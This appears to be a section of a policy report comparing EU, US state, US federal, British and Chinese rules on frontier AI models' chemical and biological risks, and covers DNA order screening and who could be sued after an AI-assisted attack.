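| | Publish a safety policy | Test models | Fixed chemical or biological limit | Power to stop a release |
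|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Partly; under the code of practice, regulators get the full policy | Yes | No | Yes, though no approval is needed beforehand |
| California | Yes | Only as the developer's own policy provides | No | No |
| New York | Yes | As in California | No | No, but large developers must register |
| Illinois | Yes | As in California, with an outside audit | No | No, but large developers must register |

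### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, by the law firm Steptoe, these are models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or that the European Commission designates as such. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations qualifies.

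*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a developer to test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also secure the model against theft and hacking. After release, it must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention weapons. The details are in a code of practice, which its drafters describe on artificialintelligenceact.eu as a voluntary way to comply. Developers that follow the code's safety chapter must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They must keep adding safeguards and reassessing until every risk is acceptable.

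Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could set very different limits for biology and both comply. The chapter is stricter about method. Developers will often have to use state-of-the-art measures unless they can "conclusively" rule out a risk with simpler ones. This resembles the rule-out standard that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, but it mainly governs how carefully a developer must work and doesn't set the level of model ability at which the developer must stop.

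A company that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *Article 92* lets it demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. *Article 93* lets it request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

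The AI Act gives officials more power over a model than any other regime in the table, but developers don't need the Commission's approval to release one. The Commission will therefore probably use Article 93 mostly after release. That may be fast enough for a hosted model, but probably not for open weights. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists a duty to notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, which could give officials some warning if they have the staff to use it.

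### California

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500m. They must publish and follow a safety policy, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The policy must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, assesses models against them and reviews its safeguards before release. By the time it releases a model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

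*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1bn in property damage. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, including those in which a model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

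This is far less harm than a pandemic would cause. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway would probably qualify because of the number of injuries. The anthrax letters, which killed or sickened 22 people, would qualify only if the property damage exceeded $1bn. The figure of 50 people determines which risks a company's policy must cover, but the company still decides how capable a model can be before it needs stronger safeguards.

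The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form, as long as the source isn't another AI model of the same general kind. This puts a version of marginal risk into law, but a developer can't use the exception to dismiss a danger because a competitor's model already gives the same answer. The companies behind several open models have used that argument to justify their releases. The exception also covers only information, and a model that diagnosed a failed experiment might provide something that no website does.

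After release, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. A developer generally has to report misuse only once someone has been hurt or property damaged. SB 53 doesn't require a report if a company discovers that a customer has obtained advice on weapons but hasn't yet used it. Anthropic's five cases of possible biological misuse would probably not have required a report.

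California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1m for each violation. For a company with $20bn in annual revenue, that is 0.005 percent of revenue, whereas the EU could fine it up to $600m, or 3 percent. Publicity and employees' reports may do more than penalties to enforce California's law, which protects employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger.

SB 53 makes it an offense for a large developer to break its own safety policy. Before the law, a company that quietly skipped a promised test risked mainly embarrassment. But precise promises are easier to break than vague ones, so the law also gives companies a reason to write vague policies. Companies can also weaken a policy if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could lawfully rewrite its CB-2 threshold in May 2026 as long as it explained the change.

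Legislators could have written a numerical threshold into the law, but without an agreed test for biological risk, a poorly chosen threshold could block harmless models or allow dangerous ones for years.

### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have gone further, barring large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set no fixed limit, so courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended text on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law drops the ban and closely follows California's.

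The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened. Their policies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which may discourage some vagueness. Penalties rise to $3m for repeat violations. To operate in the state, large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further reporting rules. Registration requires ownership and contact details, but not proof that a model is safe.

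Illinois adds an outside check through SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on safety policies, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives more detail about audits. The version cited here is the engrossed text, from before the governor's signature. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the audit's result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The deadlines for reporting incidents and the maximum penalties are about the same as New York's.

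An audit of this kind can show whether a company did what it said it would, such as running all six tests it promised. It doesn't assess whether six tests were enough or whether the threshold made sense, so a developer with a weak policy could pass every year.

None of these laws suits biological design tools. The three state laws cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 725 times what AlphaFold 3 needed. The EU's AI Office looks at whether a model can generate language, or images or video from text, according to Steptoe. A tool that produces only protein structures would normally fall outside all four laws, however dangerous its designs.

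The federal government may also challenge the state laws. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

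### The US federal government

No federal law requires developers to test general-purpose models for chemical or biological abilities before release. The government tests some models under agreements with their developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Under these agreements, the testers can advise a company but cannot overrule it.

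On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, but it might make audits normal before Illinois requires them.

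Officials have other ways to pressure a company. For example, a reported demand from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut off Fable. This kind of pressure gives the government some practical power to stop a release, but there is no published standard for when to use it.

### Britain and China

Britain also relies on voluntary agreements. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models for chemical and biological abilities, often before release, but no statute requires companies to cooperate or lets the institute block a model.

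China has more control over releases. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard included numerical limits, such as a requirement that at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers be acceptable. But the standard dealt mainly with forbidden content, such as political material and discrimination, and didn't measure uplift. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in 2025, names assistance with biological and chemical weapons as a risk, but it isn't binding.

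The Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public in China. They are poorly suited to model weights that people download in other countries. This is a significant gap because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

US law restricts who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and some of the genetic material that could produce them, but it doesn't generally require DNA suppliers to screen their orders and customers. The Biden administration tried to use research funding to get suppliers to screen. Under its 2024 framework, federally funded scientists would buy only from suppliers that did. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

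A single funding condition covers many laboratories, and suppliers must comply to sell to them. It doesn't cover a private buyer whose supplier has no federally funded customers, and this is the kind of buyer it is most important to catch. Britain's 2024 screening guidance is also voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with binding duties for sellers of sensitive biotechnology products, including synthetic DNA. If adopted, it would impose a legal check on materials whether or not the buyer used AI.

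### Who could be sued after an attack?

Victims could sue the attacker, who would rarely have enough money to pay them. They might also sue the model's developer, a company that built a product on the model, or a supplier that sold the materials. The New York and Illinois laws don't give victims a new right to sue, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's law. All three laws leave existing liability law in place.

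The most obvious claim is *negligence*, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm. Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for someone else's crime, but less so if the crime was foreseeable. A developer's safety report could help prove that it was. If a company wrote that its model might help a novice make a weapon and then released it with weak filters, a lawyer would certainly use the report as evidence. A developer's failure to follow its own safety policy might also be evidence of carelessness. A DNA supplier could face a similar argument if it skipped the screening that most of its competitors carry out.

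It may be harder to prove that the model made the difference. In a civil case, victims usually have to show that this is more likely than not. Suppose a model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by R. Among attacks that succeed with its help, the share that would otherwise have failed is

(R − 1) / R

If R is 1.4, the Active Site trial's estimate for a typical task, the share is about 29 percent. The share exceeds half only when R is above 2. American courts have sometimes used a doubling of risk as the threshold in cases about toxic chemicals, but nobody knows whether they would here. Records of the attacker's conversation with the model, if any exist, could be better evidence than an average, especially if they show that the model corrected the mistake that was holding the attacker back.

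Another possible claim is *product liability*, under which a company can be responsible for harm caused by a defective product. American courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a claim proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question. Developers may also argue that the First Amendment protects a model's answers, or that they share the immunity websites have under federal law for content other people post. The immunity argument looks weak because the developer's model writes the answers, but the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on it.

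Victims of terrorism can also sue those who knowingly give substantial help to an attack by a designated terrorist organization. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected such a claim against social media platforms over an Islamic State attack in Istanbul, because the platforms had provided ordinary services and hadn't consciously taken part in the attack. An AI developer with reasonable safeguards would probably have the same defense. A company that had repeatedly ignored warnings about a particular customer would have a weaker one.

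Victims in the EU may find it easier to win compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still show a defect and a causal link. Courts can presume these when the technical evidence is too difficult to obtain. An attacker's involvement doesn't by itself reduce the manufacturer's liability. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption would protect a university group that publishes a biological design tool, but perhaps not a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers.

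If someone removes an open model's safeguards and someone else uses the model in an attack, a court would have to decide whether the original developer is responsible. The developer would blame the person who removed the safeguards, and the victims would reply that everyone knew safeguards on open weights are easy to remove. No court is known to have ruled on such a case.
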